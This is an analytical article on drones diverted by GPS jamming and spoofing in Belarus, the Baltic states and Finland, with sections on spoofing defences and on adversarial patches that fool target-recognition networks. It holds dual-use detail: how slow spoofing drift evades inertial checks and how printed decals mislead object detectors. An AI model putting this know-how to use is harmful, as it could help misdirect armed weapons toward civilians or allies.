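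The monitoring group Belarusian Hajun counted the drones that crossed into Belarus, Russia's ally. On the night of 24–25 November 2024 there were 38, a record at the time (Basmat, 2024, *Record number of Russian attack drones entered Belarus overnight, monitoring group says*). Warrior Maven gives the group's total for that November as 151. Espreso's *390 Russian Shaheds enter Belarus in 2024* (2025) reports 145 in December, of which 36 flew out again to Ukraine or Russia and 109 disappeared. These two months account for three quarters of the year's 395 entries, which fits the timing of Ukraine's improved spoofing.

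Warrior Maven also quotes an analyst named Hardie on why so many drones went to Belarus and not back to Russia. Hardie said that spoofing works gradually and does not turn a drone around by 180 degrees. In the formula, *b* grows little by little and the drone's path bends. A moderate bend can be enough to take a drone flying across northern Ukraine into Belarus.

Some of these drones would have entered Belarus anyway. *Number of Russian drones that entered Belarus in 2024 revealed* (Babaiev, 2025) notes that they came from both Russian and Ukrainian territory. At least three of the 94 that arrived in January 2025 flew in directly from Russia (*At least 94 Shaheds flew into Belarus in January*, 2025), so Ukrainian spoofing is a less likely explanation for those. Euromaidan Press' *July records 96 Russian drones flying from Ukraine into Belarus, Belsat says* notes that Russia sometimes routes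 drones through Belarus on purpose. The counts are therefore an upper limit on how many drones Ukraine diverted there. There seems to be no comparable public count of drones that went back into Russia.

Even so, the Belarusian cases are the best large-scale evidence that an enemy can send armed drones into territory friendly to their producer. Belarus had to scramble aircraft, and its air force reportedly shot down at least one drone on the record night. The known damage was slight. Espreso lists ten confirmed cases in 2024 of Shaheds crashing or being shot down in Belarus and Latvia, and one building damaged by a falling drone. These cases count as diversion because nothing in the reports suggests that Ukraine could choose what the drones hit. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), Ukraine says Russia does the same to Ukrainian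 drones, some of which entered the Baltic states in 2026.

A year later, Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reported that spoofing was making some Shaheds land. Forcing a drone down wherever it happens to be takes much less control than choosing where it lands, which is closer to redirection. Meanwhile, more drones were getting through. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, a hit rate of 17 per cent, the third highest of any month that year.

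### Why jamming over Kyiv no longer steers drones away

By December 2026 the situation was much less favourable, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser. He said electronic warfare could neither bring down a Shahed nor direct it towards a specific area. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that two systems protect the capital, one that disrupts satellite navigation and another that disrupts radio control. Drones that can use neither satellite navigation nor radio control guide themselves and choose targets with their onboard systems. Beskrestnov said that Kyiv was now under attack essentially "anywhere".

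Beskrestnov spoke on 2 December, after 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs during the day. They killed nine people, injured at least 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. According to *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026), the adviser's point was that drones strike wherever they happen to be.

This conflicts less with the reports from 2024 than it seems to. Sending a drone into "Russian or Belarusian airspace" means pushing it into a very large region, which may be possible even if the drone can't be aimed at a specific area. The drones have also changed, and some of the newer ones have cameras and can navigate without satellites. Beskrestnov knows these weapons well but also had a case to make, since the same statement stressed that Ukraine, which produces its own electronic warfare equipment,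 depends on its partners for effective anti-drone missiles. Outsiders also can't easily check whether jamming caused the scattered pattern of hits, because only the Russians know where they had aimed.

Beskrestnov said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, although Russia used a different procedure in this attack. If Beskrestnov is right, jamming a drone that follows the normal procedure can lead it to hit something else. This is also dangerous for the producer, because a drone that lost its position soon after launch, rather than over Kyiv, would search for a target above Russian soldiers or Russian towns.

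### Antennas and encrypted signals

Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while the signals from a single spoofer or jammer come from one direction, often near the horizon. A receiver with several antenna elements can detect the difference because a signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment. The receiver can then combine the elements' signals so that anything from the suspect direction cancels out. An antenna with *n* elements can generally cancel signals from *n* − 1 directions.

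Eldosouky and colleagues describe a related check that uses separate receivers fixed a known distance apart on the same drone. When the signals are genuine, the receivers report positions about that far apart. A single spoofer makes them all report nearly the same false position.

Attackers can respond by using a separate transmitting antenna for each antenna on the victim, an advanced form of spoofing described in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025). This is much harder than ordinary spoofing, particularly against a moving drone, so the defence still has value. According to a Euronews video, the Shaheds also carried protection against jamming, but Ukrainian spoofers got false coordinates past it without the drones detecting the change.

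Encrypted military signals provide stronger protection because their pattern depends on a secret key, and a spoofer without the key cannot generate a convincing copy. Shepard and colleagues considered them incredibly difficult to spoof, but noted that an attacker could jam them and spoof the civil signals instead, if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil signals. Some experts proposed this as an explanation for Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, although Shepard and colleagues thought Iran's own account highly questionable. Removing the fallback prevents this attack, but the drone then loses all satellite navigation whenever someone jams the military signals.

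Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from receiving the genuine signals and rebroadcasting them, which engineers call meaconing. As with a replayed radio order, the attacker doesn't have to understand the message. In its simplest form, meaconing makes the victim's receiver report the location of the attacker's antenna, so it gives the attacker less freedom than composing false signals. A producer may also hesitate to put military keys into thousands of cheap drones, many of which will fall into enemy hands.

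Another option is to add a digital signature to civil signals, so that any receiver can check where they came from. In 2012, according to Shepard and colleagues, the proposals for GPS had no dedicated funding and would have authenticated each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in that time. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still describes such signatures as a defence for future satellite systems.

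### Checking satellites against inertial sensors

Inertial sensors measure a drone's acceleration and rotation, and no radio signal can alter these measurements. Starting from a known position, the drone can add them up to estimate where it has gone. But small errors also add up, so the estimate gets steadily worse, and the software normally corrects it with satellite positions.

Software can detect spoofing by predicting the next position from the inertial sensors and comparing it with the position the satellite receiver reports, as *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes. A large gap suggests a false signal. If a drone's reported position jumps 30 kilometres when its sensors show no such movement, the software can reject the new position.

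An attacker can keep the gap small by increasing the error slowly. The software then treats each small difference as ordinary sensor error and corrects its estimate towards the false position. Park and Yoo simulated this with widely used autopilot software, increasing the error by 2 to 20 centimetres a second, and the autopilot's built-in alarm never went off. A more sensitive monitor, which examined the whole sequence of small differences after the flight, detected all 20 attacks at each rate tested, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack.

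These speeds are low. At 20 centimetres a second, the error reaches 720 metres after an hour and would take almost 42 hours to reach the 30 kilometres of the earlier example. To reach 30 kilometres in two hours, a spoofer would have to shift the reported position by more than 4 metres a second. A good inertial check can therefore limit how far a drone strays even when it fails to detect the attack. However, the autopilot might have tolerated faster drift than Park and Yoo tried. The drones that flew to Belarus evidently had no check strict enough to prevent the diversion.

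Detecting an attack also doesn't tell the drone where it is. Eldosouky and colleagues proposed that a drone under attack could calculate its true position from the positions of other drones in its group and its measured distances to them. Park and Yoo found that defences of this type can miss an attack that shifts every drone's apparent position by the same amount, because the distances between those positions don't change. One such defence they tested flagged only 1.7 per cent of these attacks, below the 5 per cent false-alarm rate it was set to allow.

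Their solution is to give some of the drones an independent reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, and to let these drones correct the rest. In simulation, drones without a reference of their own recovered their positions to within a median of 39 centimetres, after spoofing had moved the group by about 10 metres. But the reference itself drifts a little, and an attack can hide within that drift. If the reference can drift at a rate γ, and the attack begins after a fraction *s* of the flight, the slowest attack that their detector can reliably catch grows at

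*v* = 2γ / (1 − *s*)

If an attack begins a quarter of the way through a flight, the fastest position error an attacker can introduce unnoticed is 2.67γ, where γ is the rate at which the reference drifts. Simulations gave a very similar limit of 2.66γ, plus 1.3 centimetres a second for random noise. With a reference that drifts by 1 centimetre a second, the error could therefore grow at just under 4 centimetres a second without being detected. If the same figures held for a one-hour flight, the drone would end up roughly 100 metres off course, which is enough to hit the wrong building but far too little to reach another country. The limit assumes that the error grows at a constant rate, and an attacker who varies the rate can stay hidden for longer.

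### Navigating by pictures of the ground

Russia has now equipped its long-range drones to check their position against the terrain. *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) describes the system, called Susanin, using details that Ukraine's military intelligence agency disclosed on 5 October 2026. Before launch, the Russians load pictures of the terrain along the planned route into the drone's computer. In flight, the computer compares them with images from the drone's camera, works out the drone's position and corrects its course. Beskrestnov said that ordinary images from Google are good enough for basic orientation. Russia had already used similar technology on its smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

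Beskrestnov also said that electronic warfare does not affect a drone that navigates by images. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation*, says more cautiously that the drones depend less on satellite signals. That caution is reasonable because the upgraded Geran-4 uses Susanin alongside satellite and inertial navigation, so the effect of a false satellite position depends heavily on which system the software follows when they disagree. If it follows the images, the false position does little harm. But the drone may have to rely on satellites again over cloud, open water or featureless fields, where its camera has nothing recognisable to match. Park and Yoo's simulated camera was accurate to about 6 centimetres within the small area its landmarks covered, but its estimates were badly wrong outside that area.

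Ukraine may try to make the ground harder for drones' cameras to recognise. Beskrestnov warned in October that the country may have to reconsider blackouts, starting with road and highway lights, if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). He says Russia is now studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which a blackout would not affect.

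## Ukrainian drones diverted into the Baltic states and Finland in 2026

The Shaheds that flew into Belarus came down in a country friendly to Russia. In 2026, armed Ukrainian drones also began to stray into friendly countries: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, all NATO members that support Ukraine. Several exploded and one hit an oil depot, which makes this the closest public case to an enemy turning a state's weapons against its friends.

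Most of the drones were probably heading for Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russia's oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Petric (2026) estimates in *Russia very unlikely to escalate after Ukraine uses NATO airspace* that the two ports handle around 40 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports, and lists five Ukrainian attacks on them between 22 and 31 March. Drones on this route fly north along the borders of Belarus, Latvia and Estonia. Ust-Luga is less than 50 kilometres from the Estonian power plant at Auvere, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*, so a fairly small navigation error near the end of the flight can put a drone over Estonia.

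### Crashes in March and April

On 23 March a drone crashed on a frozen lake in the Varėna district of southern Lithuania, about 20 kilometres from Belarus, hurting nobody. *Another drone incident in Lithuania* (Gerdžiūnas, 2026) reports that military radar did not detect the drone, which seems to have been flying below 300 metres, and that the authorities learned of the crash when a resident called them that afternoon. Soldiers found an engine of a type common in attack drones. The next day the government said the drone was Ukrainian and had gone astray during an attack on Primorsk (Reuters, *Drone that crashed in Lithuania came from Ukraine, PM says*, 2026).

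Two nights later, at 3:43 a.m. on 25 March, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere plant and exploded. Estonian World's *A drone from Russian airspace strikes the chimney* reports that the drone had crossed the border only a couple of minutes earlier. The strike injured no one, and the plant could still operate. Estonia's Internal Security Service inspected the wreckage and said it pointed to a Ukrainian drone. The same night, another drone flew from Russia into Latvia's Krāslava district, where instruments recorded a sound like an explosion. It caused no damage, and the Latvian National Armed Forces' *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified* (2026) says debris showed it was Ukrainian.

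On 29 March, a Finnish fighter pilot identified a Ukrainian AN196 Liutyi, a long-range attack drone, in flight south of the town of Kouvola. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that the air force decided not to fire because of the danger to people and property below. The drone crashed north of the town. DW reports that police found an unexploded warhead attached to it and destroyed the drone in a controlled detonation. Police found the debris of a second drone to the east.

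Two days later, border guards found another armed Ukrainian drone on a frozen lake near the Russian border (Kostina and Shumilin, *Finland confirms drone found on frozen lake is Ukrainian*, 2026). On 11 April, another drone with an unexploded warhead was found in a forest at Iitti, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Wreckage of another drone with unexploded warhead found in Finland* (2026).

### The oil depot and the first shots

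The most damaging incident came on 7 May, when three drones entered Latvia from Russia. One flew back out, and another crashed at a site searchers had not found by the next day. The third hit an oil depot in the city of Rēzekne, at least 40 kilometres from the border. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) reports that the impact damaged four empty tanks and that firefighters quickly put out the fire. According to a document from the EPP Group in the European Parliament, a Latvian officer, Modris Kairišs, concluded after examining video footage and the site that the drone had definitely carried a warhead. The ministry would not confirm where the drones came from until the investigation was complete, but within three days Ukraine's foreign minister described them as Ukrainian.

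On 17 May people found another drone in Lithuania's Utena district. Officials first thought it had carried no explosives, as LRT (2026) reported, but counter-terrorism police then found explosive material at the site. The defence minister confirmed that it was a Ukrainian drone that had gone off course (European Pravda's *Lithuanian defence ministry* (2026)).

On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia. *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to NATO, this was the first time its Baltic air patrols had fired a missile in the alliance's defence. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the drone was "most likely" Ukrainian (*The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*, WTOP). By 21 May Novaya Gazeta Europe had counted at least 15 drone incidents of all kinds in the three Baltic states since January, compared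 with nine in all of 2025.

### October and November

On 18 October a drone entered Lithuania from Poland, crossed almost the entire country and crashed in the Pasvalys district near Latvia. Daily Baltic's *Drone from Poland crashes in Pasvalys district, damaging car* (2026) reports that fragments hit the front door of a moving car but did not hurt the person inside. Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius said the drone had certainly carried explosives and was probably Ukrainian. The evidence was the debris and Ukraine's report that it had lost contact with one of its drones during an attack, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives* (2026).

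On the night of 10–11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia. People in parts of all three Baltic states received warnings to take shelter, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). One warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000. A drone had entered Lithuania from Belarus near Druskininkai, crossed briefly into Poland, turned back and flown north the length of Lithuania (Daily Baltic, *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down*, 2026). It left the country near Pasvalys, so Lithuanian investigators had no wreckage to help them identify it.

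Shooting down such drones is difficult even when radar has found them. In October the pilots could not see the drone through fog and cloud. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reported that in November they tried twice to shoot the drone down and failed. NATO's rules for its Baltic patrols require a pilot to identify a target by sight and to be certain that firing will not endanger civilians. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, who commands Estonia's forces, said Estonia would not fire if there was the slightest risk of the effects reaching Russian territory. A country at peace will therefore let some armed drones fly on, so a drone's owner cannot count on neighbouring countries to stop it if it strays.

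These accounts mention no injuries from the Ukrainian drones. That was partly luck, given the car in Pasvalys. A Russian drone did injure two people on 29 May, when it fell on the roof of an apartment block in Galați, Romania.

### Did Russia steer them there?

Wreckage can show who made a drone, but usually not why it left its route. Ukraine says Russia diverts the drones deliberately. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha first cited intelligence for this claim on 31 March, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). After the strike on Rēzekne, he said investigations had confirmed it (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace* (2026)). Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also used the word "deliberately", as quoted in Newswav's *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones*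 (2026). In June President Volodymyr Zelensky said the aim was to sow discord and weaken European support for Ukraine (Kauno diena's *Zelenskis* (2026)).

Russia has a believable motive for diverting the drones, but that is not evidence that its operators did so. A drone that leaves Russian airspace no longer threatens the port, and if it crashes in Latvia it also embarrasses Ukraine. Some people who want Russia to lose the war have also doubted the accusation. Merilo thought that Russian interference with GPS had probably made some drones go off course. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says that claims of Russia systematically "taking over" drones are probably exaggerated, noting that only a small number of the hundreds launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

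Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 56 drones over the Leningrad region on 25 March and 31 on the approach to the Baltic ports on 29 March. At least four drones came down in Latvia, Estonia and Finland on those two days, or about one for every 22 that Russia said it had destroyed. This ratio is rough, because the ministry may have inflated its count, which also leaves out the drones that got through. Still, if Russia could reliably send Ukrainian drones into NATO countries, more would probably have arrived. The low share is weaker evidence against the possibility that Russia has an unreliable method and uses it when it can.

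BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026) reports a different argument, which Marek Kohv of the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia gave to the BBC. Kohv thinks Russia mostly jams GPS, because spoofing a drone or taking control of it is more complicated and there is very little time to do it. Some of the drones that entered Estonia also landed in random places, with no clear sign that anyone had directed them. The random landings are a good reason to doubt that Russia chose where the drones crashed. But pushing a drone over a border takes far less control than choosing its crash site, and a drone diverted that way might also land in a random place.

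Ukraine's choice of route affects how likely accidents are. A drone flying 20 kilometres inside Russia will cross the border if it strays 30 kilometres towards it, whatever the cause. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the Baltic border, knowing that Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said Ukraine picks routes that minimise the danger to its allies. Long-range drones also go astray without interference, because of bad weather, manufacturing defects or errors that build up in inertial navigation.

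In one incident, Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently diverted a Russian drone into Lithuania. On the night of 15 September NATO jets shot down the drone, a Gerbera, between Kaunas and Kaišiadorys, about 100 kilometres from Vilnius. It was the first drone destroyed over Lithuania, and it carried an explosive device, which the authorities made safe. President Gitanas Nausėda said that, according to preliminary information, Russia had sent the drone to attack Ukraine and Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course (Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026)).

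Nausėda did not suggest that Ukraine had aimed the Gerbera at Lithuania, and Ukraine had no obvious reason to do so. If his account is right, ordinary defensive interference can send an armed drone deep into a NATO country without anyone intending it. Russian interference could do the same, so a drone's arrival in Latvia or Estonia is poor evidence that anyone sent it there deliberately.

### What evidence would settle it

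In May the British newspaper the Telegraph reported that a powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, might be misdirecting the drones. BB.LV notes that the story included no signal recordings, drone flight paths, intelligence data or debris analysis.

The most useful evidence would probably be a recovered drone's log, if its computer kept one that survived the crash. Gaps in the recorded positions would suggest jamming, while normal-looking positions that disagreed with the inertial sensors would suggest spoofing. If investigators found only gaps, they could rule out that false positions had steered that drone.

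If they found false positions, they would need to know how the error changed during the flight. A transmitter that protects a port may broadcast one fixed false location to every receiver in range, while someone steering a drone towards a chosen place has to keep adjusting the error to suit the drone's true position. Receivers on the ground in Estonia or Latvia might have recorded which of these was happening. It would also help to know how many drones strayed east, deeper into Russia, because if as many went east as west, jamming would be the more plausible explanation. Only Russia can count the wreckage there, and some drones may have fallen unnoticed in uninhabited areas.

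Even good technical data might not show why a drone was diverted. An operator who cared only about defending the port of Ust-Luga might push a drone approaching from the south westward into Estonia, because that would take it away from the port. Proof of intent would more likely come from written orders or intercepted conversations. Ukraine may have such evidence. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, told Reuters that the accusation was based on intelligence and was not abstract, but Reuters' report does not describe the intelligence.

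Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* concludes that the available facts do not allow a confident answer. It also considers the possibility that Russia continued its interference knowing that it was likely to send drones into the Baltic states, even though that was not the aim. After the crashes in March, Russian operators must at least have been aware of the risk. This explanation requires neither precise control over the drones nor a secret plan, and it fits the known facts at least as well as either of the others.

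The BBC also looked at a theory that Russia repairs fallen Ukrainian drones and launches them at the Baltic states. It rejected the theory because Ukraine could use the serial numbers on the parts to work out where and when it had launched each drone.

### How much the drones decided for themselves

The hit on the Rēzekne depot is hard to attribute to chance, since a drone falling at random would be much more likely to land in a field or forest. Kairišs suggested that the drone might have selected the tanks itself. Some long-range drones have early forms of artificial intelligence that search for pre-programmed targets, and the Latvian tanks may have looked like the ones the drone was meant to hit in Russia. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* adds that, according to Latvia's public broadcaster, a second drone crashed near the same depot, which would make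 chance even less likely. But Just Security reports that the second drone crashed in a field, and Latvian officials said they had no direct confirmation of the cause.

If Kairišs was right, Russian interference diverted the drone into the wrong country, and its Ukrainian software then selected the target it struck there. Russia would not have needed to know the drone's destination or steer it accurately.

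Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, at least partly contradicted the theory. She told Schifrin and Kopelev in a PBS interview broadcast on 21 May that specialists had examined two drones and found that they were not the type that chooses its own targets. She would not say more because the findings were classified. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones with a neural network that finds and attacks targets, but these are mid-range drones for use against Russian supply lines, not the long-range ones sent to the Baltic ports. The drone that crashed in October had apparently been in contact with its operators before they lost it. So the drones may have had very little autonomy, and the public evidence does not show that any of them selected a target.

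The strike on the tanks at Rēzekne does not establish that anyone in Russia selected a target. To hit the tanks by spoofing alone, an operator would have had to know the drone's programmed destination and control the error to within tens of metres. Estonia's prosecutor general said after the Auvere strike that, on the information then available, nobody had directed the drone at Estonia. A low-flying drone can hit a tall chimney by accident. All of these cases are therefore diversion at most, and redirection is unproven even at Rēzekne.

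### Accusations from Moscow

Russian media quickly presented the stray drones as proof that the Baltic states were helping Ukraine. The claim began on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and a large channel called Mash then falsely stated that the three countries had "officially opened" their airspace (BECID, *How Russian Propaganda Fabricated a Drone Attack Narrative*, 2026). Less than an hour later, the host of a major state television programme repeated this as breaking news, according to EDMO, a European organisation that studies disinformation.

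The Kremlin was more careful at first. On 31 March its spokesperson, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia would take "appropriate measures" if anyone had granted airspace for attacks. Petric judged in early April that Russia was very unlikely to escalate against the Baltic states or Finland within six months. In May, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations went further, accusing Ukraine at a Security Council meeting of planning to launch drones from Latvia and other Baltic states, and threatening retaliation. Latvia's envoy called this "pure fiction". The accusation gave Russia a possible pretext for attacking a NATO member, whether or not the diverted drones hit anything.

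### Strain between Ukraine and its supporters

The drones caused the most political damage in Latvia. Critics faulted the government for letting them fly so far into the country, and residents of Rēzekne said the warning reached their phones about an hour after they heard drones overhead. Defence Minister Andris Sprūds left office on 10 May. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa resigned a few days later, about four months before elections were due (Meduza, *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace*, 2026).

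Estonia still supported the attacks but wanted Ukraine to carry them out differently. Colonel Ants Kiviselg, head of its military intelligence centre, said Estonia had recommended routes that would keep the drones out of its airspace (Kyiv Post's *Estonia Urges Ukraine Not to Breach its Airspace*). In May, Estonia's foreign and defence ministers publicly told Ukraine to control its drones better (Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there* (2026)). By late June the foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, was calling stray drones acceptable in return for effective strikes on Russia (LRT's *Estoński minister* (2026)). If Russia hoped to turn these governments against Ukraine, it had not succeeded.

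Ukraine apologised to Finland in March, to Estonia and the other Baltic states in May, and to Lithuania in October, each time blaming Russian electronic warfare. Sybiha offered to send specialists to help Latvia, Finland and the other Baltic countries protect their airspace. After the October crash, Ukraine also offered to share information with the investigators, as Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports. A Ukrainian military source told Reuters in May that a "serious" investigation was under way into how Russia was diverting the drones.

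Ukraine has said much less about what it changed. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said in April that the Ukrainians understood the problem and were doing their best, but neither government described a new route or a modification to the drones. Ukraine has a military reason to stay near the border, because longer routes inside Russia would give Russian air defences more chances to shoot the drones down. Kiviselg accepted that no route could rule out another incursion. In October Ukraine was still losing armed drones over its supporters' territory, this time from the direction of Poland.

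## Misleading the software that recognises targets

A weapon can reach the right place and still attack the wrong target. An enemy can try to cause this by making the recognition software mislabel an object, such as identifying a friendly truck as an enemy tank. The enemy may not need to touch the weapon or send it any signal, because changing what its camera records can be enough.

### From camera image to strike

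A digital camera turns a scene into numbers. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 of them, three for each pixel. The recognition software is usually a neural network called an object detector. It multiplies these numbers by weights fixed during training and adds up the results, layer after layer. It then outputs a list of boxes around parts of the image, each with a label such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

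A much simpler program then uses the list to decide whether to attack. It might start an attack when a box has a label on the target list, scores above 0.5, lies inside the permitted area and has persisted for several frames of video. The weapon then steers to keep the box in the centre of the image until it hits.

Software that correctly identifies a type of vehicle may still be unable to determine which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the same models of Soviet-designed tanks, so even a perfect detector could not distinguish the two armies' tanks by shape.

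### How small changes cause large errors

Let *f* be the model, *x* an image and *y* its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered image *x* + *d* for which

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

Here *d* is the change to each number in the image, and ‖*d*‖ is its size, for example the largest change to any single number. Researchers usually set the limit *e* so low that a person would hardly notice the difference.

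A simplified model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of the *n* numbers in the image, and every weight is either *m* or −*m*. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each number that has a positive weight by *e* and lower each number that has a negative weight by *e*, which raises the score by *emn*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about *em*√*n*. The deliberate change therefore has about √*n* times the effect, or 960 times for a 640 by 480 colour image. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers still calculate how the output responds to each number and change each one in the direction that misleads the network more.

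An attacker who doesn't know a model's weights can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the result carries over. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much less effective this is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation. Their small image classifier labelled 73 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Attacks made with full knowledge of the model cut this to 8 per cent, and attacks made without knowledge of its design or training data cut it to 18 per cent. Secrecy made the attacker's work harder but did little to protect the model.

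An enemy on a battlefield can't change individual pixels inside a weapon's camera. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes such digital attacks from patches and textures, which people can print and put on real objects. A printed patch may change the colours in its area as much as the printer allows, but it covers only part of the object. It also has to work in every image the weapon might take, so the attacker looks for the pattern that works best on average across many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions.

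The attack is considerably weaker when one pattern must work for every vehicle and view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes attacks on software that marks which pixels of an aerial image belong to vehicles. Printable patterns fitted to individual known images succeeded on all 24 simulated test images, while a single general pattern succeeded on 42 per cent of them.

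### Hiding an object or choosing its label

An attacker may want the detector to miss an object, give it any wrong label, or give it one particular wrong label. In the last case, the attacker must find a change *d* to the input *x* that makes the model *f* output the chosen label *t*, so that *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*. If a model has 100 labels, 99 are wrong for a given object, but only one of those is the attacker's choice. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) points out that hiding an object or causing a random error usually just disrupts a service, while a chosen error can do specific damage.

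To turn a weapon on its own side, an attacker has to make the software label the producer's truck, for example, as something on the target list. If the software labels the truck a tree instead, the truck is safer than before. An enemy who hides their own tanks from the weapon keeps it from attacking those tanks but does not turn it against its producer.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) compared these goals using printed patches and real goods in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop. The patches hid a product in 69.1 per cent of cases and made the detector report a product that wasn't there in 24.0 per cent. They made it label one product as another of the attacker's choosing in only 10.1 per cent, because the pattern has to suppress the right label as well as produce the wrong one. Detecting snacks in a shop is very different from detecting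 vehicles on a battlefield, so the exact rates mean little for weapons, but the order of difficulty is probably the same.

An army that wants to hide its tanks can paint them itself, but an enemy who wants the producer's tanks attacked has to get a pattern onto them without the crews noticing. It may be easier to place a false target nearby. Armies used dummy tanks long before machine vision, and the enemy can use one without knowing anything about the model. A dummy in an empty field makes the weapon waste its warhead, but if the enemy manages to place one beside the producer's barracks, the weapon may hit the barracks.

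### Printed patterns seen from the air

Nearly all the recent aerial experiments tested ways to hide objects from the recognition software. They are good evidence of how well a pattern keeps working in real conditions, but they don't show how often an attacker could make the software give an object a label of the attacker's choice.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally added patterns to aerial photographs of cars. Strips around a car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 86 per cent on average. They also discuss a 2022 physical experiment by Du and colleagues, who printed patterns and filmed three cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. On a side street, a roof pattern cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while strips around the car left it at 43 and 75 per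 cent. In a car park, the roof pattern's results ranged from 21 to 75 per cent, depending on the car and the light. Woo and Lee suggest that roof patterns do better in practice because they move with the car, whereas small errors in placing the strips spoil the effect. The detector may still find the car when its confidence is lower.

The decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed were two metres wide. Their simulations show how quickly success falls as conditions change:

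| Condition | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Height, seen from nearly overhead | 69% at 19–30 m | 4% at 50–63 m |
| Angle away from vertical | 29% within 10° | 0% beyond 60° |
| Light | 17% in the morning | 11% in the evening |

Height matters because the camera loses detail. If a pattern has *R* small squares across a width of *s* metres, and each pixel covers *g* metres of ground, then the number of squares that fall within one pixel's width is

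*ρ* = *Rg* / *s*

With 256 squares across two metres and pixels that cover 5.6 centimetres, each pixel spans about 7 squares in width (*ρ* ≈ 7). The camera averages the squares within each pixel, so the fine detail is lost before the image reaches the model.

These rates are for the software that marks vehicle pixels. Against four object detectors, the designed patterns did at most 2.6 percentage points better than a control decal of the same size. The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 comparisons at those distances but succeeded once at closer range. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or about 5 per cent. The experiment makes a high success rate unlikely, but it cannot rule out the 12.1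 per cent that the simulation predicted.

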